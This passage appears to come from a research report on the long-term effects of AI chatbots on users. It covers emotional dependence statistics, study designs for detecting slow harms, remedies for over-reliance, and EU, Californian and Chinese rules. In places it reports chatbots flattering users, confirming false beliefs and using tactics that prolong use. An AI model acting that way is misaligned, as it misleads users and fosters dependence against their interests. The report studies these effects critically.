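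The researchers focused on people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode heavily. Each day they added to the group the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and kept following them. Among about 6,000 of these users who mostly spoke English, most showed a given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a small number showed it in more than half.

Over the following weeks, the signs became more frequent in some people but stayed level or declined in most. Some decline was likely anyway, since people entered the group on an unusually heavy day. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

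In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the source of the estimate for psychosis and mania mentioned earlier, also includes two more estimates.

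| Possible signs | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people are counted in more than one row. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million and announced tests that simulate long conversations, but did not revise the percentages.

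### Rates per conversation and rates per person

A rate of one in 1,000 conversations is easy to misread as one in 1,000 people. Suppose someone has 500 conversations, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being severe, regardless of the others. The chance of at least one severe conversation is:

1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39, or 39%

One person's conversations aren't independent of each other. A person in a crisis may have a severe conversation every night, while someone who only asks for recipes may never have one. Suppose 1,000 people have 500 conversations each, and one in 1,000 of those conversations is severe, which makes 500 in total. If the severe conversations were scattered by chance, about 39% of people would have at least one. If five people had 100 each, only 0.5% would.

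OpenAI's figures suggest that messages showing signs of psychosis or mania are considerably concentrated among certain users. If every user sent 25 messages a week and the 0.01% with such signs were spread at random, about 0.25% of users would send at least one. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07%, which on this assumption means that each affected user sends an average of three or four a week. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but they assessed each conversation separately, so their study can't show how many people were involved.

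The share of users who show heightened attachment can also depend on the period measured. The weekly share is 0.15%. The yearly share would be the same if the same people showed it every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if different people did each week. Researchers would have to follow individuals over time to know which is closer to the truth.

### What the logs leave out

Conversations usually end before their consequences appear. Someone who sends an angry message that Claude drafted, and loses a friend over it, may never mention it to Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of beliefs and actions that actually changed as a lower bound. That is reasonable for harm that users never report, but false alarms could make the counts too high.

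Researchers also can't tell from conversation logs what would have happened without AI. A man who asks Claude whether to leave his wife might otherwise have received good advice, bad advice or none. In Anthropic's 2026 sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought help elsewhere, such as from family or professionals. Some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford or reach a professional, so for them the fair comparison may be with no advice.

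Results from one company's product may not apply to another's, because models behave differently and attract users with different problems. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests, while practical advice was the largest category at 28.1%. Software development, the safest topic in the Claude study, made up a far larger share of conversations in that study. Even if ChatGPT behaved exactly like Claude on every topic, its overall rate of disempowerment potential could still be higher. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own conversations.

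## How slow effects could be detected across a population

To find out how AI changes people over years, researchers have to measure people directly and repeatedly, because conversation logs don't show whether someone can still write a letter unaided or whom they call when they are upset. Researchers have rarely done this. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the existing evidence as snapshots, "not the cumulative trajectory". Another review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), found a lack of causal and long-term evidence on how AI affects thinking.

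### Why slow effects are hard to see

Comparing AI users with non-users would largely mean comparing younger people with older ones. DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found in 2025/26 that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. Use was most common among people aged 16 to 44 and fell to 8% among those aged 85 or over. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that studying what happens when someone starts using AI also gets harder as non-users become rarer.

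Technology products also change "on a daily or weekly basis", according to a 2025 article in *Science* by the psychologist Amy Orben and the computational social scientist J. Nathan Matias, as reported in ScienceBlog's *Science Lags Behind Breakneck Tech Development*.

Users also choose their own dose, so heavy and light users may have differed before they began.

AI can affect people who never use it. If a grandson asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of ringing his grandmother, both lose a conversation. A study comparing the two might find no difference, even though both were worse off.

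AI tools have spread at the same time as other changes that could affect learning. A pupil who took exams in 2026 may have missed months of school during the pandemic and may have had a smartphone since the age of ten. A fall in national exam results could be due to AI tools, missed schooling, smartphones or a combination of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, says that independent researchers have little access to data on how people use chatbots. It also says that methods for detecting effects on society as a whole are lacking.

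### Why a small shift matters

If a skill follows a bell curve and everyone's level falls by just 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter. In a country of 50 million adults, that is about 300,000 more people in serious difficulty. A teacher with a class of 30 would not notice the change, because the expected number of such pupils would rise only from 0.7 to 0.9.

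The same average fall could also come from one person in ten losing a full standard deviation while everyone else stayed the same. If chance decided who lost the ability, the share below the old cut-off would be:

0.9 × 2.28% + 0.1 × 15.87% = 3.6%

That is a rise of well over half. If only very able people lost ability, hardly anyone would cross the cut-off. Researchers therefore need to report how the whole range of scores has changed, not just the average.

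### How many people a study needs

Small effects require large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5% threshold, a study that compares two equal groups needs about:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Effect (*d*) | People per group at the end | People per group at the start, if 20% drop out |
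|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,960 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 7,850 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. Participants who ignore their instructions raise that number further. If a fifth of the people told to stop using AI keep using it, the measured effect shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the study needs about 1.6 times as many people (1 / 0.8²).

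Testing everyone at the start reduces the number of people a study needs. If first and later scores have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies that number by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

### Repeated national surveys

A survey repeated with new samples can show whether a country's habits are changing. A possible starting point is *Large Language Models in the UK*, published in July by Enock and Margetts (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute. They surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% sought personal or emotional support from them at least occasionally, including 12% who did so very often. A quarter had deep conversations with chatbots, and 14% used them for role-play. Men's odds of seeking support were about a third lower than women's, and the odds fell by about a quarter with each extra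 decade of age.

The institute announced these results under the headline *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). One survey can't show an increase, and the report itself offers its figures as a baseline. About 1,360 respondents were weekly users. With a second survey of the same size, the smallest change that researchers could reliably detect in the 31% would be:

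2.8 × √(2 × 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,360) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The choice of sample can make a bigger difference than that. Enock and Margetts recruited volunteers from an online research platform, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. In an earlier national survey reported by NatCen, a British research organisation, the figure was 40%. About 68% of the Oxford sample used chatbots weekly, and 31% of those weekly users sought support from them, which is about 21% of the whole sample. But a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that only 35% of people used AI weekly. If 31% of those people also sought support, the national share would be about 11%. Enock and Margetts warn that their overall rates of use are unlikely to represent the country.

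Even a perfect sample would not show whether AI had caused a change.

### Following the same people

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show who changed and whether their AI use came before the change. For example, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is stronger evidence than a single survey provides, though something else, such as a divorce, could still explain both the AI use and the lower wellbeing.

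To track skills, researchers need to test the panel without AI. They could adapt the test that Liu and colleagues used and repeat it every year. Liu and colleagues warn that the losses they found might accumulate with daily use, but they did not test this. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, calls for validated measures of how competent people are without AI and for long workplace studies.

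People who take the same test every year get better at it, which could hide a decline, so researchers need to recruit some new people each year for comparison. Someone taking the test at home could also paste the questions into a chatbot, so a supervisor has to be present.

### Long trials and trials of going without AI

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial that examines, over several months rather than a few weeks, how different types of AI use change people's views of one another. Someone used to instant, agreeable answers might, for example, come to find colleagues slow or difficult. The researchers also want to know whether a chatbot's apparent gender changes beliefs about men and women, and whether people become more or less willing to help or harm others. The trial is part of a project scheduled for January to December 2026.

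A trial lasting several months would be longer than the four-week attachment trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it could still miss effects that take years to appear. Participants in any new trial will probably have used AI before, so effects that occurred when they first started using it will be hard to detect.

Another approach is to pay existing users to stop. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also had more in-person contact. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would usually have sought from AI. The break had no clear effect on mood, general wellbeing or working hours. Two weeks after it ended, the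 difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

This is rare causal evidence that practical use of AI can affect people's social lives, but the estimate is uncertain. The reported *p*-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6, which may have affected how people felt. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. In the one-day group, 26% left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

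A two-week break also shows only effects that can reverse within two weeks. Someone whose writing had deteriorated over three years would probably still write badly at the end of the break. Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, as expected if the effect builds up slowly, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) analysed the diaries of 10 South Korean workers who tried to avoid language models. Researchers can use small studies like this to learn what people miss when they go without AI and to find questions for a larger trial, but 10 people are far too few to estimate an average effect.

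### Delaying a feature

Software companies often release a feature to some users before others. If a company chose the first users by lottery, it could compare the two groups a year later. For example, it could give half of its volunteers a chatbot with a longer memory and make the rest wait. With 6,280 people in each group, a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, it could detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on loneliness. The trial would measure the effect of longer memory, not of chatbots in general, and some people in the waiting group might switch to a competitor.

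To include effects on friends and classmates, researchers would have to randomise whole schools or towns. This takes many more people, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. With 100 pupils per school and a typical degree of similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the required number rises by a factor of:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

To detect an effect of 0.1 would then take about 170 schools in each group, though adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce this.

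### Bans, outages and updates

Sometimes an outside event does what a researcher could not. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. Researchers could compare Italy with countries that kept access:

effect = (change in Italy) − (change elsewhere)

Subtracting the change in other countries from the change in Italy removes the effect of anything they share, such as a holiday. *Beyond Code* (2025) used this method and found that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also found a sizeable drop in output, but it was brief because users found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that in the first working week, the share of Italian searches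 about virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than expected.

Such evasion makes the effect look smaller. If half of the affected developers had kept using ChatGPT, a true fall of 17.4% would have appeared as 8.7%.

These studies measured output, which websites for programmers record automatically. No website records loneliness or unaided skill, so researchers can use a ban to study these effects only if they were already surveying people when it began. The same is true of outages, updates that change a chatbot's personality and bans on AI in schools. A standing panel would let researchers learn from such events without having to predict them.

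| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated national surveys | Whether a country's habits or wellbeing are changing | Who changed, and why |
| Panel with unaided tests | Whether the same people gain or lose skill, and whether AI use came first | Life events that affect both AI use and the outcome |
| Long trial of different uses | Whether one type of use causes more harm or benefit than another | Effects common to all types, and those slower than the trial |
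| Trial of going without AI | What changes when existing users stop | Losses that a short break does not reverse |
| Delayed feature | The effect of that feature, even if very small | The effect of AI as a whole |
| Ban, outage or update | The effect of a sudden change in ordinary life | Slow effects, and anything nobody measured beforehand |

### The dispute over social media

Researchers have argued for years, without agreement, over whether social media harms wellbeing. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviews usually give more weight to the trials and often conclude that the concerns are overstated.

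But trials can also mislead. If a girl leaves an app for a month while all her classmates stay, she may feel left out, even if the whole class would be happier without it. A trial that took one pupil at a time off the app could therefore find no benefit, or even harm.

Other sources rely more on testimony. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in After Babel, a newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of US parents named social media as the biggest negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents may notice harm that a questionnaire misses, but they may also blame phones for unhappiness that began at school.

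The two sides also disagree about what counts as a small effect. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. They considered this too little to justify a change in policy. Yet the figure would be about the same if the heavier-using half of teenagers scored 0.1 standard deviations below the lighter-using half. If technology caused that gap, it could put many more teenagers in serious difficulty. Researchers studying AI should therefore decide what size of effect would matter before they see results.

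Researchers should also record how much people actually use AI tools, since much of the social media research relied on teenagers' own estimates of their screen time. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, urge researchers to fix the consistent shortcomings of that work before a wave of studies on AI and young people repeats them. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias describe research on digital harms as stuck in a "failing cycle" and too slow to hold companies to account.

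### What public bodies and researchers have proposed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills", which check whether staff depend on AI too much. For example, an employer might plant an error in an AI-written document and see who catches it. The report says governments face the challenge of telling a temporary disruption from a lasting change, particularly in education, where children's early contact with AI may shape their habits.

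Both that report and the United Nations panel describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose bad policies if they act early, or act too late if they wait. The panel plans further briefs on pressing issues, possibly including child safety, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy.

Other proposals would give earlier warnings. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* argues for using reports from the people affected. Such reports could reveal a new kind of harm within days, although they can't show how common it is. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, suggest using surveys and official records to track health, relationships and other aspects of a good life after an AI system is released. They argue that a decline could be an early sign of trouble, but they have not yet tested their framework in a trial.

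### One workable monitoring programme

A national programme could combine several of these designs by following a large panel for at least five years and running trials within it. An independent body would choose people at random from official address lists and invite them in person, so that the panel included people who rarely go online.

The panel would have three equal age groups: 13 to 17, 18 to 29, and 30 or over. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two halves of each group, it would need 1,570 people in each half, or 9,420 in total. If a quarter might drop out, it should start with about 12,560. New recruits each year would replace people who left or moved into an older group.

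| Outcome | Measure | How often | Change that would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Supervised reading, writing and reasoning tasks, with new questions each time | Every year | Average falls by 0.1 standard deviations |
| Checking AI advice | Share of planted errors that people accept | Every year | Share rises by 5 percentage points |
| Social life | A standard loneliness scale and hours spent with others | Every three months | Average loneliness rises by 0.1 standard deviations |
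| Dependence | Neglect of sleep, work or friends because of AI use | Every three months | Share with serious problems rises by a quarter |

With members' consent, AI companies would supply each person's daily minutes of use, broad topics, settings and exact model version, but not transcripts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which recommends tracking the risks of AI companions over time, warns that analysing such intimate conversations creates its own privacy and surveillance risks. Companies would also publish the share of all users who show signs of distress or dependence over a year, as well as over a single week.

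When a company introduced a major feature, a lottery would decide which consenting panel members received it a year late. If half the panel took part, each group would start with 3,140 people and end with about 2,355 after dropouts. That would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations across all ages, but not within each age group.

Four outcomes in three age groups make 12 comparisons a year. At the 5% threshold, about three of the 60 comparisons made over five years would look significant by chance. A single warning should therefore lead to an investigation. It would become an alarm if it recurred the following year and also appeared among new recruits, and if a trial or natural experiment indicated that AI was a cause. Governments might reasonably act on weaker evidence for children, since a lost year of learning is hard to recover, but they should also set that lower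 standard of evidence in advance.

Reassurance would require more than the absence of a significant result, because a small or careless study can easily miss a real effect. The whole 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 standard deviations. If the true effect were zero, an 80% chance of achieving this would take:

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 2,100 people per group

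That is about a third more than the 1,570 needed to detect an effect of 0.1. The feature trial would be large enough to provide this reassurance for the panel as a whole, but only about the feature it tested. Reassurance about AI use in general would need an equally large trial in which people go without AI, and even that could miss losses that a break doesn't reverse.

The programme would also start late, because most adults already use AI. An older survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, could partly make up for this. It tested adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving in 31 countries and economies, mostly in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were arriving. If the panel reused some of those questions, researchers could check whether skills had changed before the panel's first test.

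## Design changes and rules meant to limit these effects

Companies and governments have begun to act without long-term data of this kind, and some of their remedies fit the problem better than others. A notice that the user is talking to a machine corrects the false belief that a person is replying, but it doesn't help a student who copies an essay from what they already know is a chatbot.

### Slowing people down and showing doubt

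In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 people. One made people answer before seeing the AI's answer, so they had something to compare it with. Others made them wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs. Such people were already better at rejecting wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so the designs may be least helpful to the people most likely to accept wrong answers.

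Many errors also remain when people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three further remedies on 400 people, who solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. Everyone first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a general warning, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or as reasoning without a stated answer. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to follow the advice.

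General suspicion also costs more as models improve. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 questions, and a warning makes people reject 40% of its errors but also 3% of its correct answers. If they get the question right whenever they reject an error, and wrong whenever they reject a correct answer, the warning leaves them slightly worse off:

errors avoided: 0.40 × 5 = 2

correct answers lost: 0.03 × 95 ≈ 3

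A signal that varies from answer to answer is more promising. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI. When the AI wrote "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The traffic-light ratings that helped physicians were also specific to each recommendation. Such signals help only if they appear when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a model that often guesses may not give them.

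Citing sources has had mixed results. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But the dermatology physicians were most likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's error.

### Hints in place of answers

In the Turkish mathematics trial, a chatbot that gave hints prevented most of the learning loss. Companies now offer similar tools, such as ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025. It asks guiding questions, but students can switch it off at any time.

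The chess trial gives a reason to doubt that students will leave the hint version on. Students in that trial knew that asking for the best move hurt their learning, but they asked for it more and more often. A school can choose the hint version for its pupils, but it can't stop them from opening another chatbot at home.

### Cooler chatbots and breaks

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best available test of a less humanlike style. People became less attached to a cool chatbot than to a warm one, and it was about as helpful, but they felt less understood by it.

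A cooler tone would not stop flattery, though. In the experiments on personal conflicts, replies that took the user's side had much the same effect whether their tone was friendly or neutral. But training a model to be warmer can also make it more flattering. When Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models also confirmed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad.

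Break reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025 without publishing a test of whether they work, and Joshi and colleagues found that the pop-up gave more prominence to the option to continue. Long sessions may also be the wrong target, because people in Kirk's trial grew more attached over a month of conversations that lasted five to ten minutes, too short for a break reminder to interrupt.

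Stricter time limits can fail too. In 2023 David Zendle and colleagues published an analysis of more than seven billion hours of video gaming in China. They found no credible evidence that the country's 2019 limits on children's playing time had reduced heavy gaming. The data did not show players' ages, so they could have missed a drop in heavy gaming among children alone.

### Disclosure that changes little

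Telling people that they are talking to a machine should prevent outright deception, but several experiments suggest that it does little else. Most people in the ten-country study rated the chatbot as humanlike even though they knew it was a machine, and flattery about personal conflicts had about the same effect whether people thought it came from a human or an AI.

Disclosing a commercial motive also failed to significantly reduce a chatbot's influence when Salvi and colleagues put a "Sponsored" label on promoted e-books. A notice would have added nothing for a Reddit user quoted in Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), who already knew the companion was an AI and said, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

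Disclosure is still useful where people could mistake an AI for a person, such as on a dating site or a telephone helpline, and it is easy to provide. But companies or legislatures may wrongly treat it as a remedy for attachment or manipulation.

### Training against flattery

Companies can reduce sycophancy, but the difficulty is partly commercial, because users may like the result less. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own tests. Many users found the model cold, and within about a week OpenAI announced that it was making it warmer. People also found Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot less satisfying.

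### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold, which King describes as exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to "severe harm". Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and reported that it had not reached the threshold. A chatbot that makes millions of people slightly less willing to apologise would probably never reach it, because nobody is misusing the model and no single harm is severe.

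In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users or agree for the sake of agreeing. In October 2025, the company added that ChatGPT should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. That month it also reported that an updated GPT-5 followed its rules on emotional reliance in 97% of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote these tests, and an automated system graded them. They measure how well the model avoids the replies OpenAI anticipated, but don't measure whether users became less dependent.

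Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out flattery and any attempt to optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while also helping the person find other support. The standard is sensible, but a chatbot often can't tell what a stranger would endorse on reflection.

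Claude did not always comply. According to Anthropic's own data, it was sycophantic in response to a quarter of requests for guidance about relationships. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, because outsiders could not have produced them.

### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

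- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it too requires significant harm.

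If a companion app kept a user for an extra 80 seconds every night by saying "one more thing" when they tried to leave, the user would lose about eight hours a year (80 × 365 / 3,600). De Freitas and colleagues measured a delay of that length, but nobody has tested whether the tactic would work every night. Few courts would call eight hours a year significant harm to one person, although a million such users would together lose about eight million hours a year.

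The Act can apply to harm that builds up slowly, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include cumulative effects among the factors for judging whether harm is significant. But a regulator would still have to prove that the harm had built up and that the technique had caused it, and there are almost no long-term studies that could provide that proof.

The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says that chatbots otherwise face minimal duties in most cases. According to the Bennett School article, the rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, such as facial expressions, so they do not apply to a chatbot that infers loneliness from what someone types.

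The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, helps makers of the most capable models show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, but defines it as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot's habitual flattery falls outside this definition because it isn't strategic. Signatories must also look for other risks on a comparable scale, and the code largely leaves them to judge whether gradual dependence is one.

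### Two European proposals

The European Commission announced the proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer*. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position yet. The rules would not apply until a year after the act enters into force.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas existing rules of this kind in the Digital Services Act cover only online platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The text also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome in *Assessing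 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Consumer law could therefore apply when a chatbot urges a user to keep chatting, even if the user never buys anything.

This proposal and another from September are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding part, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. But in most cases companies would only have to let users turn off addictive features. These include AI functions that simulate a personal relationship to prolong use, according to 张 (2026), *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese newspaper report on the draft.

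Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that such features should be off by default. The Commission considered this and rejected it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where people click through many settings and end up resenting the law. An off switch also works only if users recognise that they have a problem, which is least likely when the change is gradual.

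The proposal addresses losses too small for most people to notice. The Commission estimates that it would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, or about €30 for each person in the EU.

The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, deals with minors. It would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and to assess the risks before release. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that it is hard to test for such dependency. A companion that says it missed a child and promises always to be there may do no harm on any given day, but the child could come to rely on it over several months. The proposal does not expressly address how companies train their models, though training can produce the warmth and agreement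 that foster attachment.

By default, the chatbots could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh justifies the exception with the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. The evidence for the rule is thin. In Kirk's trial, memory mattered much less than warmth, though its participants were adults, and children may respond differently. The rule would also protect privacy, since people in the DeepMind study of personalisation gradually revealed more to a chatbot that remembered them.

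### California and China

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose this and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

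Few users are likely to see that reminder. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) cites a Character.ai figure of up to two hours a day for its active users, which would not trigger the reminder even in one sitting.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law has no such requirement, so companions can still urge adults to keep using them. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, so it would not cover most tools that might weaken someone's skills.

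China's rules are broader. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, which lists emotional dependency among the risks the authorities identified. CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* says providers must limit excessive use, look for signs of emotional distress and intervene in a crisis. For minors, services may not generate content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, extreme emotional reactions or harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

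Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted of the draft rules that much would depend on whether they covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules exclude customer service, workplace, education and research tools, so they don't cover a worker who gradually stops checking an AI assistant's figures.

The table shows how each set of rules applies to two gradual changes. In the first, a companion app keeps an adult up slightly later every night. In the second, a 15-year-old relies on a general chatbot for every essay plan and never learns to write one alone.

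| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Delayed bedtime | Essay plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Outside, unless someone proves significant harm | Outside |
| General-purpose AI code | Voluntary | Outside | Outside |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Probably inside, with an off switch | Outside |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Outside, because the user is an adult | Outside, unless emotional dependence is likely |
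| California's SB 243 | In force | Outside | Outside |
| China's interim measures | In force | Inside if the use counts as excessive | Probably outside |

### School restrictions

None of these laws deals directly with lost learning, and schools have acted on their own. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

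The trials of practice with AI partly support these policies, since AI reduced learning in some and improved it in others. A complete ban blocks helpful uses as well as harmful ones, and it can't control homework, where a pupil in a hurry has the most reason to copy. New York's focus on younger children is easier to defend because they are still learning basic skills that older students already have, but the trials described here tested teenagers and adults.

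### The case against intervening

Many people like the features that regulators want to limit. In one experiment, more than half of the participants picked the sycophantic chatbot from three options. An adult who wants a flattering AI companion may reasonably object to the government making that choice for them, since the government would not forbid a flattering friend.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a choice means little when people don't know what is influencing them. Fewer than one in four people noticed that the chatbot was steering them towards sponsored books. This is a good argument against hidden sales goals and false claims of loneliness, but a weaker one against warmth that people have knowingly asked for. Letting users turn that warmth off respects them more than banning it does.

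The objection is weaker for children, but politicians still raise a version of it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill on AI companions for minors, he said the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

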